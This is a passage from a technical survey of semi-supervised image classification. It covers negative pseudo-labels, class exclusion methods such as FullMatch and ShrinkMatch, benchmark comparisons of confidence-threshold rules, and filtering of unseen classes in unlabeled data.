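Negative labels lowered the error by 1.32 points with 1,000 labels and 0.28 with 4,000. The uncertainty thresholds lowered it much more, by 5.54 and 1.73 points, even compared with the better-calibrated version. Accepting equal numbers of pseudo-labels per class in the first ten rounds also lowered the error by about three points with 1,000 labels.

Negative labels unsurprisingly contribute little, since few images lack a positive label late in training. After ten rounds with 1,000 labeled images, 93% of the unlabeled images had a positive label. Of the remaining 3,371, 2,988 had negative labels, with an average of 6.57 each. Negative labels probably helped more in the early rounds, because the first selection gave positive labels to only 20,217 of about 49,000 images.

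Mixup, a stronger augmentation that trains on blends of two images, reduced the error more than negative labels did. The error fell to 7.30% without negative labels, although Rizve and colleagues also loosened the positive thresholds for that run.

The uncertainty test also made the exact confidence threshold less important. On CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, the first accepted pseudo-labels were about 83% correct whether the threshold was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With confidence alone, their accuracy rose from 55% to 64% over the same range. The comparison doesn't include the number of pseudo-labels each rule accepted, so part of the difference may come from UPS accepting fewer.

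Kage and colleagues list UPS at 93.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, about two points below FixMatch. But UPS doesn't depend on pairs of lightly and heavily augmented copies, which makes it easier to use on data such as video. It also suits images that can have several labels, where training requires information about which classes are absent as well as which are present.

### Excluding classes by rank in FullMatch

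A fixed cutoff can miss the images that most need negative labels. UPS softens its predictions with a temperature of 2, which raises the seven small probabilities for the blurry photograph from 0.02 to about 0.056 each. These are just above the 0.05 cutoff, so UPS doesn't rule out any classes.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data*, use each class's rank instead. Their method, FullMatch, adds adaptive negative learning to FixMatch:

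1. For every unlabeled image in the batch, take the top class on the light copy, however low its confidence.
2. Find the smallest k, at least 2, for which that class is among the top k on the heavy copy of every image.
3. On each light copy, give a negative label to every class ranked below k.
4. Train the heavy copy on those labels, adding up −log(1 − p(c)) over the excluded classes.

If k is 3, the blurry photograph gets negative labels for all seven unlikely classes. Early in training, the predictions for the two copies often differ, so k is large and the method rules out few or no classes.

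Because one image can raise k for the whole batch, the rule also depends on batch size. If each image independently had a 0.5% chance of falling outside the top five, no image would fall outside it in 73% of batches of 64, but in only 11% of batches of 448. Anyone who changes the batch size should therefore check how many classes the method still excludes.

FullMatch's second component, entropy meaning loss, applies to images that pass the threshold. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes that have not been ruled out, so that none competes with the pseudo-label. This raises the model's confidence, so more images pass the threshold.

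On one set of 400 CIFAR-100 labels, negative labels alone improved accuracy by 0.99 points, the second component alone by 0.79, and both together by 1.64. Negative labels improved accuracy by 0.91 points when used only on images below the threshold and by 0.15 when used only on images above it, so most of their benefit came from images that FixMatch would have ignored. *Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition based on Dynamic Threshold and Negative Learning* (2026) uses negative labels only for such images.

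Chen, Tan and colleagues added both components to FixMatch and FlexMatch. The table gives error rates before and after:

| Data | FixMatch (%) | FlexMatch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 7.47 → 5.89 | 4.97 → 4.44 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 42.55 → 40.58 | 39.94 → 37.40 |
| SVHN, 40 labels | 3.81 → 2.35 | 3.92 → 2.52 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 1.96 → 1.99 | 2.63 → 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 100 labels per class | 43.66 → 42.56 | 41.85 → 40.42 |

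With four labels per class, several of these gains are about as large as the spread in results between different draws of the labeled examples. FixMatch gained nothing on SVHN with 1,000 labels, where it was already 98% accurate. The FlexMatch results on SVHN come from newer runs and are much better than the published ones.

### Shrinking the set of classes

*Shrinking Class Space for Enhanced Certainty in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ShrinkMatch, which leaves out the classes that the model confuses with its first choice. It removes the second most likely class, then the third, and so on, until the confidence in the top class, rescaled over the remaining classes, reaches the threshold τ. It then trains the model's prediction on the heavily augmented copy to favor the top class over the others that remain.

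For the blurry photograph, removing dog and deer raises the confidence in "cat" to 0.75, which would pass the threshold of 0.7 that Yang and colleagues use on ImageNet. At a threshold of 0.95, the method has to keep removing classes until only cat and one unlikely class, such as truck, are left. The model then learns little more than that the photograph looks more like a cat than a truck. If the photograph really shows a dog, this does no direct harm, because "dog" is not in the comparison.

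Yang and colleagues found that training the main classifier this way made its confidence rise too fast. They therefore train a separate output head, which shares the network's features and is discarded after training. They tested several uses of the rejected images on two sets of 400 CIFAR-100 labels:

| Training on rejected images | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.04 |
| All classes, one-hot labels, main classifier | 47.61 |
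| All classes, one-hot labels, separate head | 38.31 |
| All classes, soft labels, separate head | 37.18 |
| Shrunken set, one-hot labels, main classifier | 39.35 |
| Shrunken set, one-hot labels, separate head | 35.76 |

Training a separate head on soft labels, without shrinking, achieves more than half of the 3.28-point improvement. One of these two label sets is also unusually favorable to ShrinkMatch. The gain was 5.96 points on that set and between 0.60 and 1.99 on the other four tested, for an average of 2.18. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the gain varied less, from 0.89 to 1.43 points across three sets.

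The best threshold was stricter than usual. On one label set, accuracy rose from 59.58% at a threshold of 0.70 to 65.00% at 0.95 and 65.80% at 0.98. Lucas and colleagues found that a strict threshold does less harm when training still uses the rejected images.

### Training on candidate sets

A candidate set lists the classes that may be right, without choosing among them. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. For cat, dog and deer, that total is 0.86, so the loss is 0.15. Ruling out the other seven classes as a group gives the same loss.

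In *Candidate Pseudolabel Learning*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) use candidate sets to adapt CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. They add classes to an image's set from most to least likely until the total probability reaches a threshold, which they reset each round based on the model's confidence on all unlabeled images. A class stays in the set only if the image is among those with the highest probabilities for that class, typically the top 3% to 5%. This second test balances the classes, but the percentage must be adjusted to the number of classes. With ten classes and a cutoff of 5%, at least half the images would have no candidates and drop out of training.

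On a set of aerial photographs, the candidate set contained the true class almost 85% of the time, compared with about 70% for a single pseudo-label. Adding classes to a set can only make it more likely to contain the true one, so training results are a better test. Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced the single pseudo-labels in an existing method, LaFTer, with candidate sets and used no labeled images. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.2% on satellite images and from 74.6% to 77.3% on CIFAR-100, but only from 93.3% to 93.4% on a set of everyday objects. On most data sets, most images had a single candidate by the end of training, so some of the gain probably comes from the class balancing. Without the balancing, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 76.1%.

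### When ruling out classes fails

With two classes, such as dog and cat, a negative label adds nothing, because "not a dog" means "cat" and −log(1 − p(dog)) equals −log p(cat). With three classes, ruling one out still leaves two possibilities. *Semantic Consistency Regularization with Large Language Models for Semi-supervised Sentiment Analysis* (2025) keeps only the most and least likely classes for uncertain texts. If a review is predicted to be positive with probability 0.55, neutral with 0.43 and negative with 0.02, the model learns only that the review is more positive than negative.

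A fixed cutoff has a different problem when there are many classes. If a model gives 100 classes equal probability, each gets 0.01, so a cutoff of 0.05 would rule out all of them, including the right one. UPS used 0.05 on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10. Its uncertainty test would not prevent this error if the ten passes gave nearly the same output. A cutoff well below 1/C, where C is the number of classes, is safer.

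Exclusions also fail when the model consistently ranks the true class low. If it classifies hairless cats as frogs or dogs on both the lightly and heavily augmented copies, FullMatch's k stays small and "cat" gets a negative label each time. Agreement between the copies shows that the predictions are stable, not that they are correct. Training on these negative labels lowers the probability of "cat" further, reinforcing the mistake.

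Each excluded class adds to the risk of ruling out the true one, even when the model is well calibrated. In the blurry photograph, each of the seven excluded classes has a 2% chance of being the true class, so the chance of excluding the true class is 14%. An overconfident model may give each of them only 0.5%, which makes the risk appear to be 3.5% when it is actually 14%. The usual calibration error does not measure this problem directly because it covers only the top class.

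### Checking the exclusions

Labeled examples can show how often a rule excludes the true class, provided the model has not trained on them. With few labels, one option is to divide them into five parts and train five models, each without one part. The check then runs as follows:

1. Apply the exclusion rule to the held-out images as if they had no labels.
2. Count the images whose true class is excluded, overall and for each true class.
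3. Compare the result with chance. Excluding m of C classes at random removes the true class from m/C of the images.

Scoring each exclusion separately can make a poor rule look good, because with 100 classes a random negative label is right 99% of the time. If the rule often wrongly removes one particular class, that class should be exempt from exclusion. If the errors are spread over many classes, the cutoff should be lower or k larger.

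Chen, Tan and colleagues decided against a held-out set because it would use up scarce labels when there are only four per class, and would slow training if the model had to process it at every step. Checking only occasionally would avoid most of the delay, but not the shortage of labels. Showing that the error rate is at most 1% takes about 300 held-out images with no wrong exclusions, by the approximation used earlier for impurity.

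*An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) builds a related idea into UPS, measuring uncertainty with sets of possible classes. Conformal prediction uses held-out labeled examples to make these sets large enough to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If the unlabeled images resemble the held-out ones, ruling out only the classes outside the set would exclude the true class for at most about 5% of images. That limit is an average over all classes, so the rule could still wrongly exclude a rare class much more often.

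## How large the measured gains are

Most papers that propose a new threshold rule report a gain over FixMatch, but its size depends partly on which implementation of FixMatch they use. TorchSSL, a codebase that Zhang, Wang and colleagues released with FlexMatch, removes much of that variation by running every method with the same networks, optimizer and number of training steps. Wang and colleagues later used it for FreeMatch, as did Chen, Tao and colleagues for SoftMatch.

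### Error rates by label budget

These are the TorchSSL error rates in percent, with the spread over three runs:

| Data and labels | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 24.79 ± 7.65 | 27.28 ± 14.09 | 13.85 ± 12.04 | 8.07 ± 4.24 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 ± 0.28 | 8.93 ± 3.11 | 4.97 ± 0.06 | 4.90 ± 0.04 | 4.91 ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86 ± 0.05 | 5.16 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.09 | 4.88 ± 0.18 | 4.82 ± 0.09 |
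| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21 ± 0.08 | 4.36 ± 0.11 | 4.19 ± 0.01 | 4.10 ± 0.02 | 4.04 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42 ± 0.82 | 44.82 ± 0.96 | 39.94 ± 1.62 | 37.98 ± 0.42 | 37.10 ± 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.03 ± 0.16 | 27.15 ± 0.22 | 26.49 ± 0.20 | 26.47 ± 0.20 | 26.66 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20 ± 0.12 | 21.88 ± 0.07 | 21.90 ± 0.15 | 21.68 ± 0.03 | 22.03 ± 0.03 |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81 ± 1.18 | 2.19 ± 0.18 | 8.19 ± 3.20 | 1.97 ± 0.02 | 2.33 ± 0.25 |
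| SVHN, 250 | 2.02 ± 0.02 | 2.04 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 2.29 | 1.97 ± 0.01 | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96 ± 0.03 | 1.97 ± 0.01 | 6.72 ± 0.30 | 1.96 ± 0.03 | 2.01 ± 0.01 |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97 ± 4.14 | 34.52 ± 4.30 | 29.15 ± 4.16 | 15.56 ± 0.55 | 21.42 ± 3.48 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.25 ± 0.33 | 6.39 ± 0.56 | 5.77 ± 0.18 | 5.63 ± 0.15 | 5.73 ± 0.24 |

The gains are large with few labels and close to zero with many. On STL-10, FreeMatch's error is 20.41 points lower than FixMatch's with 40 labels and 0.62 points lower with 1,000. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the difference is 0.11 points, or 11 images in a test set of 10,000.

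Averaged over all 12 settings, the error is 15.67% for FixMatch and 11.26% for FreeMatch. About 95% of that improvement comes from the five settings with four or fewer labels per class. In the other seven, the average gain is 0.4 percentage points.

A lack of room for improvement explains only part of this. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, every rule has a lower error than the 4.62% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues got by training on all the labels, though they used only light distortions for that run, so it isn't a true lower limit. But on CIFAR-100, training on all the labels gave an error of 19.30%. FixMatch with 10,000 labels is almost three points above that, and the best adaptive rule closes only half a point of that gap.

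The smallest label budgets also give the noisiest results. Wang and colleagues highlight a gain of 5.78 points over FlexMatch on CIFAR-10 with ten labels. Given the spreads, the standard error of that difference (roughly how far it would vary by chance) is about 7.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the 20-point gain over FixMatch on STL-10 is about eight times its standard error.

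FixMatch seems to do poorly on STL-10 partly because it treats the classes unevenly. Wang and colleagues report precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right), recall (the share of a class's images that the model finds) and F1, which is low if either of those is low. With 40 labels, FixMatch scored 0.66, 0.58 and 0.54, while FreeMatch scored 0.85, 0.84 and 0.84. If these are averages over classes, FixMatch's F1 is below both its other scores because precision and recall are far apart in some classes, which happens when a model assigns most images of one class to another.

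No threshold rule is best on every benchmark. FreeMatch leads on STL-10 and SoftMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, while FixMatch beats Dash at every label budget on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues ran a Friedman test, which compares methods by their ranks, on seven methods and four data sets. It showed that the methods are not all equally good, but it does not identify which ones differ.

Published margins are also hard to compare because some are relative and others are in percentage points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that FlexMatch reduces FixMatch's error rate on STL-10 with 40 labels by 18.96%, a relative reduction equal to 6.82 points. Wang and colleagues report a 13.59% gain for FreeMatch over FlexMatch in the same setting, but that figure is in points and equals a relative reduction of 47%. Chen, Tao and colleagues swap two of SoftMatch's margins over FlexMatch in their text,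 but their table shows gains of 2.84 points on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels and 7.73 points on STL-10 with 40.

### ImageNet and training speed

On ImageNet, the gain hardly shrinks as labels are added:

| Labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (about 100 per class) | 43.66 | 41.85 | 40.57 | 40.52 |
| 400,000 (about 400 per class) | 32.28 | 31.31 | – | 29.49 |

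SoftMatch's error is 3.14 points below FixMatch's with 100,000 labels and 2.79 points below with 400,000, or 400 per class. On CIFAR-10, where the largest budget is also 400 labels per class, SoftMatch's error is only 0.17 points lower. The number of labels per class is therefore a poor guide to the likely gain unless the difficulty of the task is also considered.

Some of the ImageNet gain may come from faster learning rather than a better final model. Wang and colleagues trained for about a million steps with a batch size of 128, compared with 1,024 in the original FixMatch experiments, and found that the models were only starting to converge at the end. They also don't report how much the results varied between runs.

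FlexMatch needs far fewer steps than FixMatch on the smaller data sets, but accepting more pseudo-labels early does not always speed up training. On STL-10 with 40 labels, Dash failed to learn properly for the first 100,000 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large share of pseudo-labels it accepted.

### How the evaluation protocol affects the gains

TorchSSL saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the papers report the one with the lowest test error. Each result is therefore the best of about 1,000 measurements on the test set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this convention because FlexMatch learns quickly and then begins to overfit, after about 800,000 steps on CIFAR-100. The older convention of reporting the median of the last 20 checkpoints would penalize a fast method for training too long.

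They also report the medians, so it's possible to see how much the choice matters:

| Data and labels | FixMatch: best / median (%) | FlexMatch: best / median (%) | FlexMatch's gain: best / median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 / 7.99 | 4.97 / 5.19 | 2.50 / 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86 / 5.12 | 4.98 / 5.33 | −0.12 / −0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.03 / 29.19 | 26.49 / 28.11 | 1.54 / 1.08 |
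| STL-10, 250 | 9.81 / 12.34 | 8.23 / 9.27 | 1.58 / 3.07 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 6.25 / 7.38 | 5.77 / 6.15 | 0.48 / 1.23 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96 / 2.06 | 6.72 / 12.90 | −4.76 / −10.84 |

Using the median never changes which method wins here, but it roughly doubles FlexMatch's advantage on STL-10 and more than doubles its disadvantage on SVHN. The medians are closer to what someone without a labeled test set should expect.

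The implementation matters even more. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues reported FixMatch errors between 11% and 14%, depending on the type of distortion, while TorchSSL's FixMatch has an error of 7.47%. Sohn and colleagues used the median of the last 20 checkpoints, but TorchSSL's median error is also lower, at 7.99%. At least three points of the difference must therefore come from the code, the choice of labeled images or chance, which is more than any threshold rule gains over FixMatch within TorchSSL on the same task.

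The size of a reported gain can depend on the strength of the baseline, as Dash's results show. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Dash beat FixMatch by about two points in the original Dash experiments but lost by 1.46 points in TorchSSL. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Dash had nearly the same error in both sets of experiments, about 44.8%, but its gain fell from 5.1 points to 1.6 because FixMatch did better in TorchSSL.

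The FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch papers also report identical FixMatch results, including the spread across runs. If FixMatch happened to score unusually low on STL-10 in the three runs behind those results, all three papers report gains over it that are too large.

Long training times are an obvious reason for running so few seeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *USB* that testing FixMatch on all five data sets with TorchSSL takes 335 days on a single V100 GPU. One run on CIFAR-100 takes about 300 hours.

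### Learning the threshold by gradient descent

FixMatch and SoftMatch use quite different rules but score within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, so the exact threshold may not matter much. Liu and colleagues take this view in MTSSL (July 2026) and learn the threshold by gradient descent.

A hard threshold has no useful gradient, because moving it slightly usually changes nothing. MTSSL therefore replaces the hard cutoff with a steep but smooth one:

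1. Each image gets a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · (confidence − h))), where h is the threshold. An image exactly at the threshold has a weight of 0.5. One that is 0.03 above it has a weight of 0.95, and one that is 0.03 below has a weight of 0.05.
2. The threshold is h = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Gradient descent adjusts t, which can take any value, while h stays between 0 and 1.
3. The loss includes a penalty of 0.02 / √(1 − h), which grows without limit as h approaches 1.
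4. The network's weights change at every step, and t changes once every 20 steps.

The penalty is about 23 times as steep at a threshold of 0.95 as at 0.60. The learned threshold settles where raising it slightly would increase the penalty by as much as it reduces the unlabeled loss. Neither the penalty nor the unlabeled loss depends on whether the pseudo-labels are right, so the learned threshold is not an estimate of the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

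Anyone reimplementing MTSSL should also check how the loss is scaled. The printed formula adds the losses of the unlabeled images instead of averaging them. If the formula is right, a larger batch would weaken the penalty relative to the rest of the loss.

Liu and colleagues ran three configurations of MTSSL on top of FreeMatch, each with a different threshold during training. The accuracy curves nearly overlapped on CIFAR-10 with 40 and 250 labels, SVHN with 250, and STL-10 with 1,000. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the curves were similar but did not overlap. They conclude that semi-supervised learning is much less sensitive to the threshold than expected.

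Most of these settings are weak tests because almost every rule reaches the same error. CIFAR-10 with 40 labels is more informative. Lowering a constant τ there sharply raised the errors of both FixMatch and FlexMatch, so the choice of threshold matters, even though the overlapping curves show that several gradually changing thresholds work equally well.

MTSSL's own results help separate the general level of the threshold from the treatment of individual classes. Liu and colleagues added the learned threshold to FixMatch, which has one threshold for all classes, and to FreeMatch, where they kept the class scaling and the fairness loss. These are the accuracies in percent:

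| Data and labels | FixMatch | FixMatch with learned threshold | FreeMatch | FreeMatch with learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 92.53 | 93.77 | 95.10 | 95.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 95.14 | 95.15 | 95.12 | 95.21 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 53.58 | 56.05 | 62.02 | 63.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 71.97 | 72.29 | 73.53 | 74.58 |
| SVHN, 40 | 96.19 | 98.02 | 98.03 | 98.03 |
| SVHN, 250 | 98.03 | 98.03 | 98.03 | 98.06 |
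| STL-10, 40 | 64.03 | 66.47 | 84.46 | 85.41 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 93.75 | 93.98 | 94.37 | 94.47 |

On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, learning the threshold raises FixMatch's accuracy by 2.47 points but leaves it six points below FreeMatch. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the remaining gap is 18 points. In these two settings, class scaling and the fairness loss seem to matter much more than the threshold's overall level. The exception is SVHN with 40 labels, where the learned threshold alone closes the gap. Class scaling also lowers the average threshold, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of scaling by class from the effect of a lower threshold.

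The gains over FreeMatch are less certain. The largest, calculated from the means, are about one point, on CIFAR-100. But Liu and colleagues state a weight decay of 0.0005 for all their experiments, while the TorchSSL runs used 0.001 on CIFAR-100. Their caption gives five runs, yet most of their baseline results exactly match TorchSSL's three-run results, so they probably did not retrain the baselines with the new weight decay. The gains are best calculated from the means because several of the printed improvements don't match the differences between them. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, for example, the printed gain over FixMatch is 1.49 points, but the means differ by 1.24.

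Liu and colleagues also tried six values for the penalty's weight on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and on STL-10 with 1,000. Accuracy varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points, but on both datasets only the value they chose, 0.02, beat FreeMatch.

Repeating the main comparison with a second form of penalty again gave small gains. However, seven of the 16 new results have exactly the same mean and spread as before. This would be very unlikely in separate runs, so the second comparison adds less support than it seems to.

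### Starting from a pretrained network

All the TorchSSL results come from networks with random starting weights. The USB benchmark starts from pretrained networks, which cuts training on images from about a million steps to 200,000 and a CIFAR-100 run from 300 hours to 11. Testing FixMatch on all 15 image, text and sound tasks takes 39 days on one processor. Wang, Chen and colleagues left CIFAR-10 and SVHN out of USB because the best methods already did about as well on them as training on all the labels.

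USB also includes a labels-only baseline. These are its error rates in percent on images, again from the best checkpoint of each run:

| Data and labels | Labels only | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | AdaMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 35.63 | 30.45 | 30.19 | 27.08 | 21.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 26.08 | 19.48 | 18.90 | 17.67 | 17.01 |
| STL-10, 20 | 47.02 | 42.06 | 43.34 | 37.58 | 36.25 |
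| STL-10, 40 | 26.02 | 24.05 | 25.90 | 23.40 | 23.30 |
| Satellite images, 20 | 27.12 | 12.48 | 9.44 | 7.07 | 5.70 |
| Satellite images, 40 | 16.90 | 6.41 | 7.00 | 5.58 | 4.92 |
| Tissue images, 80 | 59.91 | 55.95 | 57.00 | 57.23 | 57.87 |
| Tissue images, 400 | 54.10 | 50.93 | 50.93 | 52.06 | 52.28 |
| Birds, 5,959 | 41.55 | 31.74 | 32.56 | 33.09 | 31.54 |
| Average | 37.15 | 30.39 | 30.58 | 28.97 | 27.79 |

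Pretraining matters far more than the threshold rule. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, a pretrained network in USB has an error of 26.08% without using any unlabeled data, while the best rule in TorchSSL has an error of 37.10%. With pretraining, the error of plain pseudo-labeling falls from 87.45% to 25.29%. The comparison favors USB because its network had already trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, and the 400 labels do not include those.

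The differences between threshold rules also shrink. FlexMatch's advantage over FixMatch falls from 6.48 points to 1.81 on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, and from 6.82 to 0.65 on STL-10 with 40 labels. The differences remain larger with two labels per class, where AdaMatch beats FixMatch by 9.18 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.78 on the satellite images. AdaMatch also uses distribution alignment, so its threshold may not account for most of its advantage.

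FlexMatch does worse than FixMatch on the tissue and bird images. The gap on the bird images is 1.35 points, well beyond the spread between runs. That dataset is long-tailed, so the result is consistent with FlexMatch's reliance on classes of similar size. ReMixMatch has the lowest average error on the image tasks, 26.43%, and uses no confidence threshold. It combines alignment with blended images and an extra task, predicting how far an image has been rotated.

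The sound tasks are a cleaner comparison, because for most of them Wang, Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint on separate validation data. The average error was 31.91% with labels only, 24.63% with FixMatch, 24.47% with FlexMatch, 23.61% with AdaMatch and 28.56% with Dash. Nearly all of FlexMatch's improvement over labels only therefore came from using the unlabeled recordings, which FixMatch already does.

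### Vision foundation models

The pretrained networks in USB are small by current standards. With larger ones, the usual test sets become too easy to be very informative about semi-supervised learning. Zhang, Mai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the unchanged features of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, and reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They therefore chose six data sets on which such classifiers do poorly. The tasks are classifying textures, scenes, aerial photographs and retinal scans, counting objects in computer-generated images, and judging distance in driving photographs.

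They then fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two techniques that train small added components and leave most of the network unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two label budgets on each data set:

| Model and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
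| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 |

The average gains over labels-only fine-tuning largely disappear. SoftMatch keeps a gain with CLIP, but with DINOv2 all three rules do worse than labels alone. FineSSL, a method designed for pretrained models, also averages below labels-only fine-tuning in all four cases.

SoftMatch's results vary widely between tasks. On the aerial photographs with two labels per class, it beats labels-only fine-tuning by 10 to 21 points in all four combinations. On the driving photographs, it loses every time. With DINOv2 and LoRA, ten labels per class give 71.7% accuracy there without unlabeled data and 27.9% with SoftMatch, barely better than guessing among the four distance classes. Without the driving photographs, SoftMatch's average is 6.9 and 3.7 points higher than labels-only fine-tuning with CLIP, 0.9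 higher with DINOv2 and AdaptFormer, and 0.7 lower with DINOv2 and LoRA. The driving task therefore causes most of SoftMatch's average deficit, but no spread is reported, so it is unclear how stable this failure is.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labeled images before running SoftMatch, but SoftMatch still lowered its accuracy. On the driving photographs, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.1%, compared with 27.9% when SoftMatch started from the original model. On textures, it fell from 68.4% to 63.5%, slightly worse than when SoftMatch started from the original model. They chose these data sets because SoftMatch had done badly on them, so the losses are probably larger than on a typical task.

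These results look worse for threshold rules than USB's, where FixMatch beat labels-only training in every image setting. The two studies used different tasks and evaluated methods differently. USB reports the best checkpoint on test data, so a run that improves and then collapses can still score well. Zhang, Mai and colleagues tuned without held-out labels, which makes their comparison more realistic but may disadvantage methods with more settings to tune.

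## When the unlabeled data contains classes the model has never seen

The threshold rules so far assume that every unlabeled image belongs to one of the labeled classes. Images collected from the web rarely meet this condition. If a folder of cats and dogs also contains horses, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to mislabel each horse as a cat or a dog.

A confidence threshold does not reliably remove the horses. The classifier gives each class a raw score, and softmax, the function that converts the scores to probabilities, uses only the differences between them. With two classes,

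P(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(cat score − dog score))

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Dog that looks like a cat | 3.8 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Horse | −6 | −2 | 0.98 |

The horse fits neither class, but its dog score is four points above its cat score, the same gap as for the clear dog. At τ = 0.95, training includes the horse, labeled as a dog, and leaves out the real dog that looks like a cat. Low confidence means that the known classes are hard to tell apart, not that the image is unfamiliar. Here the horse's low raw scores would show that it is unfamiliar, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee low scores for unfamiliar images, because adding the same amount to all of an image's scores leaves the loss unchanged.

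*Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yu, Ikami and colleagues, 2020) measured how well a model's confidence separates images of known classes from other images. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that the model is more confident about a random image from a known class than about a random image from outside those classes, so 50% is no better than guessing. With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images, confidence scored 54% against photographs of scenes and 32% against random noise. With house numbers as the known classes, it scored 3% against one kind of noise, which means the model was nearly always more confident about the noise than about the digits.

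### The class-mismatch experiment

Much of the concern about unseen classes goes back to an experiment by Oliver and colleagues. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels per class. The unlabeled images came from four classes, and the experiment varied how many of those were among the six labeled ones. At 25% mismatch, one of the four was an unseen class. Adding unlabeled data from mismatched classes could raise the error above that of training on the labeled images alone. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for each level of mismatch, and say doing so might narrow the gap.

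Each unseen class added to the unlabeled set replaces a seen one, so the number of useful images falls as the number of harmful ones rises. Losing useful images can explain why the benefit shrinks, but it doesn't easily explain a result worse than training on the labeled data alone, unless the uneven mix of remaining classes also does damage.

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding foreign images without removing any others. They used CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, added photographs of scenes, and trained with MixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch that has no confidence threshold. MixMatch's accuracy without the foreign images was 87.65%.

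| Scenes added | Share of unlabeled images | MixMatch accuracy (%) | With Yu and colleagues' filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 88.16 | 84.82 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 82.98 | 86.20 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.32 | 86.65 |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.30 | 85.83 |

Adding foreign images did harm here, since the number of useful images never changed. Foreign images take up room in each batch, but training was long enough for every image to appear about 1,000 times, even in the last row.

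### Filtering out unfamiliar images

Yu and colleagues' filter uses a separate score for how foreign an image is:

1. Give every labeled image a score of 0 and every unlabeled image a score of 1.
2. Train the network to predict these scores. Many of the 1s are wrong, because most unlabeled images belong to known classes, but a network with a high learning rate is slow to memorize wrong labels.
3. From the tenth epoch on, replace each unlabeled image's score with the network's own prediction after every epoch.
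4. After 100 epochs, start training the classifier as well, using only unlabeled images whose score is below a cutoff. Otsu's method, which splits a histogram into two groups, sets the cutoff automatically.

With 10,000 scenes added, the filter kept 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, and 99.4% of the images it kept were from CIFAR-10. But the table shows that the filter lowers accuracy when few foreign images are present. Yu and colleagues attribute this to Otsu's method, which sets a poor cutoff when one group is much larger than the other.

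Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, instead add a detector to FixMatch. It consists of one yes-or-no classifier per class, so the dog detector estimates whether an image is a dog at all, and not whether it is more like a dog than a cat. Training works as follows:

1. For each labeled image, train the detector of the correct class to answer yes, and the other detector most inclined to say yes to answer no.
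2. For each unlabeled image, train the detectors to give similar answers on two different crops. A small extra loss rewards decisive answers.
3. After ten epochs, take the classifier's top class for every unlabeled image and check that class's detector. If it gives a probability below 0.5, leave the image out.
4. Apply FixMatch, including its confidence threshold, to the rest. Repeat the selection every epoch.

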